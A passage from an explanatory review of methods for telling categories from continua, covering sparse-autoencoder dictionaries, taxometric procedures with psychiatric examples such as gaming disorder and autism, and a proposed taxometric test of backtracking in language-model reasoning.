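- **Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features.** On average, those with 65,536 or 131,072 directions were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, such as those of places and species.

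The third result suggests that feature splitting may happen because the autoencoder is forced to use too few directions at once, not because there are no basic features. In the Gemini model, a small dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, narrower features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" replaced it, and in the largest dictionary the broad feature returned. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more directions for each text, the broad feature no longer dropped out at medium sizes.

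K-means clusters became steadily smaller as K increased, while larger dictionaries kept about the same number of broad features and added narrow ones. Evidence that dictionary features persist is therefore not evidence that k-means clusters do.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Leask and colleagues showed that no dictionary they examined was a complete list of basic features. Peng and colleagues found that many features recur across dictionaries, but around 30% of the features in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had no match in at least one larger dictionary, and at least 41% did not carry over between training sets. They also tested models that produce a single embedding for a whole text, whereas Leask and colleagues tested the internal activations of models that write text, which Peng and colleagues suggest testing next.

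### What this means for dictionaries of 5 to 15 states

Neither study tested dictionaries as small as those of Venhoff and colleagues, and the recovery principle guarantees little at that size. Suppose the share of texts containing an atom falls with its rank $r$ in proportion to $r^{-1.5}$. The shares of all atoms beyond the fifteenth then add up to about half the share of the most common atom. Even if $C$ were as low as 1, only the most common atom would be certain to appear in a dictionary of size 15. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so a small dictionary could still recover more than one.

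The theory also suggests that a small dictionary can save space by mixing two atoms that often occur together into one direction, which Peng and colleagues call a molecule. One direction in their dictionary of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise. In a dictionary of 15 reasoning states, a "checking" direction might similarly combine words of doubt, references to earlier lines and repeated arithmetic.

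Such a mixture could be stable across seeds. Venhoff and colleagues found that features in a dictionary of size 15 matched in 93.3% of cases when they changed the seed, and they inferred that the taxonomy mainly reflects the geometry of the activations. This is a fair conclusion about the influence of the seed. But that geometry could also make the best mixture of correlated atoms return from every seed, just as the geometry of the points determines the cut across the long rectangle.

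The predictions of Peng and colleagues suggest two more demanding tests. Researchers could train dictionaries of 15, 50, 500 and 5,000 directions on the same reasoning traces and see whether the "checking" direction appears at every size. They could also train one dictionary on mathematics and another on law, and see whether the direction appears in both. A direction that passed both tests would be a much better candidate for a real feature than one that had only reappeared after a change of seed.

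Even then, it would be a feature rather than a state in a partition, because Venhoff and colleagues assume that one to three categories describe a typical sentence.

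## How do taxometric methods tell a category from a continuum?

Taxometric methods test whether people, or other cases, belong to a hidden category or differ only by degree. They examine how the relationships between several measurements change from low to high scorers, so they can work even when the data show no visible gap. Psychologists developed them to study mental disorders. As of December 2026, there appears to be no taxometric study of how language models reason.

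The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues introduced taxometric methods in technical reports in the 1960s. Meehl thought that a small group of people had a distinct vulnerability to schizophrenia. He couldn't observe this vulnerability directly, so he needed a way to infer from outward signs whether the group existed. The measured signs are called indicators, the category is called the taxon, and everyone outside it is called the complement.

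*Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) uses the example that dogs and cats differ in kind, while tall and short people differ in degree. Members of a category can still vary (Ruscio, 2015), just as some dogs are larger than others.

### Why a mixture of two groups creates a correlation

Suppose an animal shelter houses dogs and cats. Among the dogs, weight is unrelated to how often they bark, and the cats don't bark at all. In the shelter as a whole, heavier animals bark more on average, because most of the heavier animals are dogs. This correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups, so it disappears in a room with only dogs or only cats and is strongest in a room with equal numbers of both.

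For two indicators $x$ and $y$, the covariance in a mixed set of cases is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = p\,\mathrm{Cov}_T + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_C + p(1-p)\,D_x D_y ,$$

where $p$ is the share of category members, $\mathrm{Cov}_T$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_C$ are the covariances inside and outside the category, and $D_x$ and $D_y$ are the differences between the two groups' averages. Suppose the indicators are unrelated within each group and both averages differ by 2. The covariance is then 0.36 when category members make up 10% of the cases, 1.0 when they make up half and 0.36 again when they make up 90%.

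A researcher doesn't know which cases belong to the category, but she can sort them by a third indicator. If the category exists, low-scoring cases will mostly be outside it, high-scoring cases will mostly be inside it, and those in the middle will be mixed. As scores increase, the covariance between the other two indicators should therefore rise to a peak and then fall.

Suppose instead that three bell-shaped indicators all reflect a single continuum, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Among cases with the same score on one indicator, the covariance between the other two (in standard units) is 0.5 − 0.5², or 0.25, whatever that score is, so the curve of covariance against score is flat.

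Two groups can be separate categories in Meehl's sense even if no single measurement shows a gap between them. Taxometric researchers usually want the groups' averages to differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator. At that distance, two equally large groups with bell-shaped score distributions still overlap by about 53%. The separation is in a hidden variable, and researchers have to infer it from several imperfect indicators.

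### MAMBAC, MAXCOV, MAXEIG and L-Mode

MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", needs only two indicators, an input and an output. The researcher sorts the cases by the input and makes a series of cuts along it. At each cut, she subtracts the mean output of the cases below from the mean output of the cases above. Ruscio and Wang's software makes 50 cuts by default, starting and ending 25 cases from the extremes.

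If there is a category, the difference peaks near the cut that best separates the groups. Suppose half the cases are members, with an average output of 2, and the rest average 0. If the input sorts the two groups perfectly, a cut in the middle gives a difference of 2. A cut with only the lowest 10% below it gives 1.11, because the cases above it now include non-members. On a continuum, the curve is bowl-shaped, with the smallest differences near the middle and larger ones toward both ends. For two bell-shaped indicators with a correlation of 0.5, the difference is about 0.80 standard deviations at the middle cut and 0.98 at the 10% cut.

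MAXCOV, or "maximum covariance", applies the covariance formula directly. It needs three indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator and calculates the covariance of the other two within successive groups of cases. Plotted across the groups, the covariance should show a peak if there is a category and a flat line if there is a continuum.

MAXEIG, or "maximum eigenvalue", extends MAXCOV to more than two outputs. The researcher divides the sorted cases into overlapping windows, with neighbouring windows typically sharing 90% of their cases. In each window, she builds a table of the covariances between the outputs, replaces the variances on the diagonal with zeros, and takes the largest eigenvalue, which summarises how strongly the outputs vary together. The expected curves are the same as for MAXCOV.

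L-Mode, or "latent mode", uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into a single score, with no sorting. The researcher then plots the distribution of that score, which should have two peaks if there is a category and one if there is a continuum. Combining indicators helps because their random errors partly cancel. For example, if two equally large groups differ by 1.25 standard deviations on each of four indicators, and the indicators are unrelated within the groups, the groups differ by 2.5 standard deviations on the combined score. That is enough to produce two peaks, even though no single indicator has them.

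Meehl wanted researchers to trust a result only if several different procedures agreed. MAXCOV and MAXEIG are too similar to count as different procedures. *Using the Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses* (Ruscio, Carney and colleagues, 2017) found that the two procedures' results had a correlation of 0.999 across 100,000 simulated samples. Researchers therefore usually combine MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode.

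### Comparing the curve with simulated data

Early taxometric researchers judged the curves by eye, comparing them with examples from idealised data. This left plenty of room for people to see the shape they expected. In 2007, John Ruscio and two colleagues proposed comparing each curve with simulations tailored to the data. The researcher:

1. calculates the curve for the real data
2. simulates one large population with two groups and another with a continuum, both with approximately the same distributions and correlations as the real indicators
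3. draws many samples from each population, each as large as the real one, and averages their curves
4. measures how far the real curve lies from each average curve.

The distance in the last step is the root mean square of the differences at all points on the curve. With FitDim as the distance from the continuum's curve and FitCat as the distance from the category's curve, the comparison curve fit index is

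$$\mathrm{CCFI} = \frac{\mathrm{FitDim}}{\mathrm{FitDim} + \mathrm{FitCat}} .$$

Index values near 0 support a continuum, values near 1 support a category, and 0.5 supports neither. For example, if the real curve differs by 0.06 from the continuum's curve and by 0.02 from the category's, the index is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. Researchers usually treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous, and more cautious ones use 0.40 to 0.60.

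The index compares only two explanations. Distances of 0.60 and 0.20 would also give 0.75, even though both simulations would fit ten times worse. A researcher therefore still needs to check the curves to see whether at least one simulation resembles the data.

To simulate a category, the researcher also has to assume how common it is. The researcher can repeat the analysis for 39 assumed shares, from 2.5% to 97.5%, and plot the index for each. If there is a category, the plot should peak near its true share. A weighted average of the plotted values gives an overall value.

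Taxometric methods have been very accurate in simulations. Ruscio and colleagues report that the average index from the three procedures, with a threshold of 0.5, classified 98.0% of simulated samples correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when researchers excluded the 5.2% of samples with values between 0.45 and 0.55. Single procedures were less accurate, with MAXEIG alone correct in about 92% of cases. The way researchers calculate the index can also affect accuracy. MAMBAC classified 94.4% of samples correctly when they averaged its curves before calculating the index, but 83.0% when they calculated an index for each curve and averaged those.

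These figures come from simulated samples that contained either exactly two groups or a continuum, so they don't show how the method performs on other structures. Half the samples were categories and half were continua, and a "category" result is less reliable when categories are rarer than that. If only one in ten of the things that researchers study were a category, and the error rate were 2% in both directions, about one in six "category" results would be wrong.

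### An example: gaming disorder

Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, asked whether teenagers with gaming disorder are a distinct group. They used surveys of German ninth-grade students from 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019, and report a total sample of 36,630. (The published sizes of the four surveys don't add up to this figure, but the sample is very large by any count.)

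The students rated 18 statements about their gaming, two for each of nine symptoms in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The symptoms include preoccupation with games, failed attempts to cut down and lying about time spent playing. The researchers added the two ratings for each symptom to get one indicator. They also analysed a set of four indicators that approximates the stricter definition in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification.

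To check whether the data were suitable, they provisionally divided the students by whether they met the diagnostic threshold of five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms or all four of the ICD-11 ones. The two groups differed by at least 2.3 standard deviations on every indicator, well above the usual minimum of 1.25. The researchers then ran MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode and calculated the index for each assumed share of students with the disorder.

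| Sample | Nine DSM-5 indicators | Four ICD-11 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.311 | 0.175 |
| Boys | 0.162 | 0.046 |
| Girls | 0.390 | 0.268 |

All six values support a continuum, although the result for girls on the DSM-5 indicators is only just outside the more cautious ambiguous band. Kliem and colleagues conclude that the diagnostic threshold doesn't mark a natural boundary. They recommend setting thresholds by outside criteria, such as truancy or being unable to work because of gaming.

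The data had some weaknesses. Most students reported few symptoms, so all the indicators were strongly skewed. The simulated data reproduced this skew, however, so skew alone is unlikely to explain values as low as 0.046. Among students below the threshold, the average correlation between indicators was also above the usual maximum of 0.30, at 0.42 for the DSM-5 set and 0.51 for the ICD-11 set. The researchers suggest that such correlations may themselves be a sign of a continuum. This is plausible, because students below a cut-off on a continuum still differ in severity, which makes their symptoms rise and fall together. The students also reported their own symptoms, and a sample of patients in treatment might give a different result.

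### When taxometric methods fail

Ruscio and Wang recommend:

- at least 300 cases
- at least 50 cases in the suspected category, making up at least 10% of the sample
- at least four possible values for each indicator
- a difference between the groups of at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator
- correlations of no more than 0.30 between indicators within each group.

A data set's strength in one respect can sometimes make up for its weakness in another. One demonstration used 350 simulated cases, a quarter of them in a category, with skewed indicators that took only six values and were correlated within the groups. The average index over the whole profile was still 0.635, which correctly favours a category, compared with 0.724 for cleaner data.

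**Correlations between indicators within each group** make the peak less distinct. In the earlier example, covariance rose from 0.36 to 1.0, a factor of 2.8, as the share of category members rose from 10% to 50%. If the indicators also had a covariance of 0.5 within each group, the total would rise from 0.86 to 1.5, a factor of only 1.7.

Rare categories may never produce a complete peak. With 50 windows and 90% overlap, each MAXEIG window contains about 17% of the cases. In a sample of 1,000 with only 20 category members, the top window would be about 12% members even if the cases were sorted perfectly. The covariance would rise at the end of the curve without falling again.

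Skewed indicators can produce a similar curve without any category. If most scores are close to zero and the rest are widely spread, indicators have more room to vary together among high scorers. Comparing the results with simulated data that have the same skew reduces this problem, but a rare category and a skewed continuum are still hard to tell apart.

**Small samples** make the whole curve unreliable. With 300 cases, each of those windows has only about 51, so random variation can easily create or hide a peak.

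Taxometric procedures look for one boundary at a time, so data with more than two groups violate their basic assumption, and the index doesn't allow for a third possibility. Mixing several dimensions causes related problems. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues, 2025) analysed questionnaires from about 2,000 Greek secondary students. Three scales measuring different goals for learning separately gave average index values between 0.24 and 0.28, which clearly favour a continuum. When the researchers pooled the scales, the average rose to 0.37 and MAXEIG alone gave 0.54, a result they regard as ambiguous.

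The recommended checks can't establish that groups exist, because a researcher must divide the cases into groups before running the checks. Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021) make this point about their own checks in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*. Ruscio and Wang simulated a continuum and cut it in half. The halves differed by an average of 1.63 standard deviations and had average internal correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, so the data passed the checks even though there were no groups.

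The way researchers collect data can also create a false category. If raters expect people to fall into two types, their ratings may form two groups. A sample that combines patients from a clinic with healthy volunteers may leave out many people in between.

Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, tried to avoid both problems by using eye tracking as well as ratings and by including people with other developmental conditions. Their main set of indicators, from 512 participants, gave an average index of 0.627, which favours a category. Nine of their ten sets gave values above 0.55. Agreement between eye tracking and ratings makes rater expectations a less likely explanation. But nearly half of the eye-tracking participants had an autism diagnosis, far more than in the general population, so the choice of participants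 could still have affected the result.

### Latent class, latent profile and factor mixture models

Other researchers fit a complete statistical model of the hidden groups. In latent class analysis, the indicators are usually answers such as "yes" and "no". The probability of a set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \mid c) ,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of cases in class $c$. Multiplying the probabilities means that the indicators are unrelated within each class, an assumption known as local independence. Latent profile analysis usually makes the same assumption but uses continuous indicators, so it is a type of mixture model.

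Both methods can find classes in a continuum because they attribute any correlation between indicators to differences between classes. Suppose several indicators reflect one dimension and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Two equally large classes whose averages differ by 1.41 standard deviations on every indicator would produce the same correlations, since the covariance formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.41², or about 0.5. Correlations over the whole sample therefore can't distinguish one dimension from two classes, so Meehl looked at how covariance changes along a third indicator.

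In *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018) give an example of the two approaches disagreeing. They asked 329 Greek students nine questions about the structure of matter and chose a model with two classes, high achievers (26%) and low achievers (74%). In a second group, of younger pupils, they found three classes (low, intermediate and high). Classes ordered from low to high could easily be sections of a continuum, and the taxometric results were ambiguous.

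Factor mixture models allow for both groups and degrees. Within each class $c$, an indicator depends on a continuous factor $\eta$:

$$y_j = \mu_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\mu_{jc}$ is the indicator's average in that class, $\lambda_{jc}$ is how strongly it reflects the factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random error. With one class, this is an ordinary model of a continuum. If the factor doesn't vary within classes, it becomes a latent profile model. Researchers can therefore fit all three versions and compare them with BIC or on new data.

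| Method | Variation within a group | Can it represent a continuum? | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxometric analysis | By degree, with weakly related indicators | Yes | Two |
| Latent class or profile analysis | Unrelated indicators | Only by cutting it into classes | Any |
| Factor mixture model | By degree along a shared factor | Yes, with one class | Any |

Factor mixture models are the most flexible of these methods, but they require more assumptions about the shape of each group, and one skewed group can again look like two. Errors in estimating noise can also make graded data look like two groups. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), which adapts tests of consciousness from brains to language models, compares a two-state model with a graded one on simulated graded data. The comparison favoured two states in six of 19 trial sets. Both models used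 the same noise estimate, which was about 13% too low in the direction that mattered. The remedy was to estimate the noise separately within each model.

Some studies of reasoning already use mixture models. *PRISM* (2026), for instance, describes a method that fits them to compressed activations from the first token of each reasoning step, which is close to latent profile analysis. The method assumes that the data fall into groups, so the groups it fits are not evidence for categories.

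### How could researchers test whether backtracking is a category?

Two studies are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *SEAL* (2025) reports that reflection, changes of approach and ordinary calculation look distinct in t-SNE plots of activations, especially in deeper layers, but t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares a continuous model of activations with one that adds a category effect. However, the test concerns how six language models represent numbers on either side of 10 and 100, not how they reason.

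A taxometric test of backtracking could use the same procedures as the gaming study, with sentences in place of students. Researchers would first need a definition. *Language Matters* (2025) defines backtracking as abandoning an approach that won't work and explicitly trying another. Shahariar and colleagues' definition also includes rereading the question. The narrower definition would suit a first test better, because the broader one may combine several behaviours.

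The researchers would then need at least three indicators, preferably from different sources. Four possibilities are:

- **A probe score.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. Its score would measure how strongly a sentence's activations resemble those of known examples of backtracking.
- **Next-token entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token just before the sentence begins. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely.
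- **Wording.** A separate language model could rate from 0 to 10 how far the sentence departs from the line of work before it.
- **Change of answer on resampling.** Researchers could have the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the sentence and 50 times from just after it. If 70% of the first set and 20% of the second reach the same answer, that answer's share has changed by 50 percentage points.

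A probe used as an indicator should be trained on examples from other problems, because a probe trained on the test sentences could separate them by memorising their labels. Researchers should also use the probe's raw score rather than convert it to a probability, because the conversion can make a smooth scale appear to have two peaks. If raw scores were spread evenly from −6 to 6, the standard conversion would put about 63% of the probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

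The probe's training labels are another source of error. If the same language model labelled the training examples and rated the wording, its mistakes would affect both indicators and make them correlated within the groups. A rater who knew the study was about backtracking might also give mostly very high or very low ratings, so the instructions shouldn't mention the category.

Resampling adds a less obvious correlation between entropy and change of answer. Two sets of 50 completions will give slightly different answers even if the sentence being tested has no effect. If the model is evenly split between two answers, the sets will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. If it favours one answer 95% of the time, they will differ by about 3.5 points. Sentences written under uncertainty would therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whether or not they involved backtracking.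 Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing two sets of completions from the same point and subtracting their average difference from the measured change.

#### Why not use the activations directly?

An activation contains thousands of numbers, but any single coordinate is unlikely to differ by 1.25 standard deviations between backtracking and other sentences, because models usually spread information across many coordinates. Coordinates may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to backtracking, such as the particular word being processed or its position in the text, so a taxometric analysis could detect a category of punctuation instead.

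Compressing the activations with principal component analysis also breaks the requirement that indicators be only weakly related within groups. The new coordinates have zero covariance over the whole sample by construction. If the means of two equally large groups differed by 2 on each of two coordinates, that difference would contribute 1 to the covariance, so the covariance within the groups would have to average −1 to cancel it.

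#### Choosing the sentences

Sentences from the same trace are not independent, because they concern the same problem and each one influences those that follow. Suppose researchers took 100 sentences from each of 100 traces, and sentences from the same trace had a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, the 10,000 sentences would carry about as much information as 917 independent ones.

A few unusual traces could also create a false category. If several problems were very hard for a model, most sentences in those traces might have high entropy and change the answer often. These sentences would group together because the problems were hard, even if they weren't a distinct type of sentence. The simplest fix is to pick one sentence at random from each of several thousand traces, all on different problems. This would take a lot of compute, since 5,000 sentences would require 500,000 resampled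 solutions.

Backtracking may also be too rare for the test. If it made up 2% of sentences, a sample of 5,000 would contain 100 examples, which is enough in number but well below the recommended 10% of the sample. Adding sentences that contain "wait" would raise the share, but it would also favour the clearest cases and could create an artificial gap between backtracking and other sentences. Sampling sentences from places where backtracking is naturally more common, such as right after an intermediate result, would be safer.

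#### Interpreting the result

Researchers should fix the indicators and the ambiguous band before they see results. They could then test the procedure on a property they control, for example by inserting an error into half of the traces and checking whether indicators of the model's response reveal two groups.

An average index of 0.70 would be evidence that a boundary separates backtracking from other sentences. The researchers should then repeat the analysis without the wording indicator. If the index fell to 0.30, the category would probably reflect only phrasing, since a model either writes "wait" or doesn't. An index of 0.30 with all four indicators would suggest that backtracking is a matter of degree, from a small correction to a completely new approach, though it could still affect the answer.

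A clear positive result would support only one boundary in a list of six states, and researchers would have to test the others separately. If all six states were real, the sentences outside the backtracking category would be a mixture of five groups, which could create correlations among the indicators and weaken the test. Researchers would therefore need indicators that distinguish backtracking from the other five states but differ little among those five.

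## What did psychiatry learn from the same dispute?

Psychiatrists have long argued about whether diagnoses such as depression and schizophrenia are distinct conditions or sections of a continuum. The evidence favours a continuum for most conditions, although a few may be true categories. Psychiatrists also learned how a sample or a clustering method can produce apparent groups where none exist, and why a category can be worth keeping without a natural boundary.

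### Why manuals use categories, and what critics objected to

Before 1980, psychiatrists who saw the same patient often disagreed about the diagnosis. The third edition of the DSM, published that year, gave explicit criteria for each disorder to reduce this disagreement. In the current edition, for example, major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest.

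Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, say that explicit criteria dramatically improved agreement on diagnoses, at least in research that uses structured interviews. The criteria also gave clinicians, teachers and statisticians a common language. But agreement about where to draw a line is not evidence of a natural boundary, and the same is true of the labels for reasoning steps.

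Critics object that the thresholds are arbitrary. A person with four symptoms of depression does not qualify for the diagnosis. But Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that people below the threshold are often impaired too, and that patients can cross it in either direction from one week to the next. Patients with the same diagnosis can also have little in common. The rule for major depression allows 227 combinations of symptoms. Because some criteria cover opposites, such as sleeping too little or too much, two patients can meet the rule without sharing any symptoms.

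Diagnoses also overlap far more than separate diseases should. Shani and Stade cite findings that people with one anxiety disorder are six times more likely to have another, and that 20% to 50% of people with anorexia later develop bulimia. Earlier editions of the DSM did not allow clinicians to diagnose autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the same child, but the current edition does. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* (Deserno, Bathelt and colleagues, 2022) cites comparisons in which 20% to 80% of children with autism also met the criteria for ADHD. Researchers who give each reasoning step exactly one label impose a rule similar to the earlier DSM's, so they can't discover overlap between their categories.

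Kendell and Jablensky mainly asked whether there are "zones of rarity" between disorders, meaning regions with few patients. Some intermediate cases are acceptable. A few people have bodies that are intermediate between male and female, for example, but they are uncommon enough that the two categories remain valid. Most attempts to find such zones between related psychiatric disorders, or between a disorder and normality, had failed. Small changes in the definition of depression also produced large changes in the number of people who had it, which suggests that many people are close to the boundary. Still, Kendell and Jablensky did not conclude that natural boundaries were absent, because they thought researchers had mostly not yet done the right studies.

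They also criticised how psychiatrists had validated diagnoses. In an influential 1970 paper, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence, including family studies. If patients' relatives had higher rates of the same disorder, Robins and Guze took this as a strong sign that the disorder was a valid entity. But relatives would also resemble each other if the disorder were a continuum, as they do in height. When a diagnosis predicted outcome imperfectly, Robins and Guze inferred that the criteria needed refinement, and did not consider that there might be no boundary to find. Comparing reasoning clusters with random labels has the same weakness, because a continuum could also pass that test.

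Kendell and Jablensky proposed calling a diagnosis valid only if a zone of rarity surrounds its symptoms, or if a clear qualitative difference, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, underlies it. A diagnosis has utility if it gives "nontrivial information about prognosis and likely treatment outcomes" (quoted in *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses*). They concluded that most diagnoses had not been shown to be valid but that many were useful. For diagnoses based on symptoms, validity is close to the separation claim, and utility is close to projectibility. Reserving "valid" for categories with sharp boundaries seems too strict, since colloids have no sharp boundaries and still support good inferences. But the distinction between validity and utility is sound, and studies of reasoning states would be clearer if they made it.

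### HiTOP, a dimensional alternative

In 2017, a consortium of researchers proposed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, which groups symptoms by how often they occur together. The lowest level contains narrow symptoms and traits. Higher levels contain broader dimensions such as fear, which links phobias and panic, and distress, which links depression and constant worry. Fear and distress belong to a broader dimension called internalising, and the top level is a general tendency towards mental disorder. A patient receives a profile of scores rather than a list of diagnoses.

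HiTOP treats overlap between diagnoses as information about their shared dimensions. Its supporters cite evidence that these dimensions account better than DSM categories for heritability, impairment and the effects of environmental risks. Dimensional scores also keep information that categories discard. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Kristian Markon and colleagues estimated that continuous measures of mental disorder were about 15% more reliable than categorical ones and about 37% more valid, as measured by their correlations with other variables.

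If a bell-shaped symptom score has a correlation of 0.5 with later impairment, replacing the score with a diagnosis for the top 10% of people lowers the correlation to about 0.29, because everyone on the same side of the cutoff now gets the same value. Replacing a model's continuous "checking" score with a yes-or-no label would lose information in a similar way if checking is a matter of degree.

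Gerald Haeffel and colleagues argued in *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations* (2022) that HiTOP groups symptoms by surface resemblance without a theory of what causes them. A zoologist who worked this way might group whales with sharks. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to most DSM categories, which also describe symptoms rather than causes.

Another problem is that HiTOP relies heavily on factor analysis, which summarises correlations using continuous dimensions. It assumes dimensions just as k-means assumes groups. A well-fitting dimensional model is therefore not enough to show that a disorder is a continuum. Researchers need tests that could favour either categories or a continuum.

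### What taxometric studies found

Taxometric methods provide such a test. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, searched for all taxometric studies published up to January 2020. They found 279 articles with 502 findings, each a conclusion about one characteristic in one sample. Most characteristics were mental disorders or personality traits.

Researchers used the comparison curve fit index, which runs from 0 (continuum) to 1 (category), for 317 of the findings, from 183 articles. For the other 185 findings, they used older methods, such as judging curves by eye.

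| | With the index | Without the index |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 317 | 185 |
| Favoured a category | 16.7% | 57.8% |
| Favoured a continuum | 75.7% | 42.2% |
| Ambiguous | 7.6% | Not recorded |

The average index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Mental disorders averaged 0.42 and normal variation, such as personality, averaged 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haslam and colleagues divided the findings into 17 areas, and none clearly favoured categories.

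Researchers found far fewer categories when they used better methods. Haslam and colleagues report that, after adjusting for the area of study, a finding was 4.88 times more likely to favour a continuum if researchers had used the index. This figure must refer to odds, because 42% of the findings without the index already favoured a continuum, and 4.88 times 42% is more than 100%. The difference is especially clear for schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia and close to the vulnerability that Meehl originally looked for: 29 of 33 findings favoured a category without the index, compared with only one of 11 with it.

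These comparisons were not randomised, and the studies with the index were mostly more recent, so other improvements may have contributed. Samples with too few people who have a rare disorder could also bias results towards continua. Haslam and colleagues checked this by comparing community samples with clinical samples, where disorders are more common. The average index was almost the same, at 0.410 and 0.401, so rarity is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could still explain some individual results.

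Seven characteristics met the criteria for a plausible category: alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, paedophilia and biological sex. Biological sex is a useful check because a method that never detected it would not be credible. The evidence for most of the others was thin. At least two research groups had to have found a category, and most of the candidates barely met this requirement.

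### Autism and the choice of sample

Autism is the most contested of these candidates. Two studies that both favour a category show why.

In *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, James, Dubey and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,139 adults' answers to a 50-item questionnaire. Many of the adults were students, and others were recruited through social media, including online forums for people with autism and their families. All four taxometric procedures favoured a category, with index values between 0.67 and 0.86. Frazier and colleagues combined seven existing samples of children and young people aged up to 22.

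| | James and colleagues | Frazier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,139 adults | 512 to 16,755 children and young people, depending on the measure |
| Measures | Self-report questionnaire | Eye tracking, clinicians' observations and parents' reports |
| Share with an autism diagnosis | Not recorded | 45% to 81% |
| Average index | 0.67 to 0.86 for single procedures | 0.52 to 0.75 for ten sets of indicators |
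| Estimated size of the category | 12% to 17% with three procedures, 36% with the fourth | 34% to 84% |

Neither sample resembles the general population, where about 2% of people have autism. This matters because adding people from the extremes of a continuum can leave too few in the middle.

In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with simulated data. They created one trait with a bell-shaped distribution and no categories, and assumed that everyone in the top 1% received a diagnosis. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten people with the diagnosis, so researchers often recruit patients separately. To imitate this, the simulation added 1,000 more people with the diagnosis. Three indicators measured the trait with some error.

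In 1,000 repetitions, the median index was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, which looks like overwhelming evidence for a category. When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew 2,000 people at random from the same continuum, the median fell to 0.47. Mixture models produced the same error, with BIC always favouring two groups over one when the added patients were included.

Toffalini and colleagues also reviewed 14 taxometric articles on autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment, which contained 85 analyses. Of the 31 analyses where they found or strongly suspected this kind of mixing, 20 favoured a category, compared with only 8 of the 54 where mixing was probably absent. ADHD and language impairment looked like continua. Every study that tested whether autism itself is a category concluded that it is, but all of them involved some mixing, so the review leaves the question open.

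Frazier and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their samples included children with other developmental conditions, who might have filled a gap between autism and typical development. They also report support for a category in data from single samples. But a single sample can contain a disproportionate number of patients. Among the participants whom clinicians had observed, about 81% had autism and only 7% had no developmental condition.

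The way the indicators were built may also have affected the result. For the main eye-tracking index of 0.627, Frazier and colleagues combined measurements in whatever way best predicted an autism diagnosis. When they combined the same kinds of measurements to predict the severity of autistic traits, the index was 0.518, which is ambiguous. Raw eye-tracking measurements also favoured a category, so the choice of combination does not explain the whole result. But the difference between the two indices shows that training an indicator on yes-or-no labels can push the answer towards a category, and the same could happen with a probe for backtracking.

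The estimated boundary was also unstable. Two ways of grouping items from the same questionnaire put 84% and 37% of the same 16,755 participants in the autism category, so even if the category exists, these analyses do not establish who belongs to it. Frazier and colleagues also found that continuous scores correlated more strongly with measures such as IQ than their categories did. They recommend using scores in research, even though they believe autism is a category.

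A sample can also hide a category. In studies of language impairment, the suspected category made up only 4% to 10% of about 600 children, or fewer than 60. A taxometric curve might easily fail to show a group that small. One study increased the share to about 16% and still found a continuum, which makes the result more convincing. A sample of only patients would have the opposite problem, with almost nobody outside the category.

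### Depression biotypes from brain scans

In 2017, Andrew Drysdale and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had found four subtypes of depression, which they called biotypes, in brain scans. The project included 1,188 people, but the clusters came from 220 patients. The researchers measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, which gave more than 30,000 measurements per patient.

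They then selected the brain measurements most closely related to the patients' symptoms. They used canonical correlation analysis to find combinations of these measurements that correlated as strongly as possible with combinations of symptoms. One pair of combinations mostly concerned loss of pleasure, and another mostly concerned anxiety. The researchers scored each patient on the brain combination from each pair and clustered the patients into four groups by those scores.

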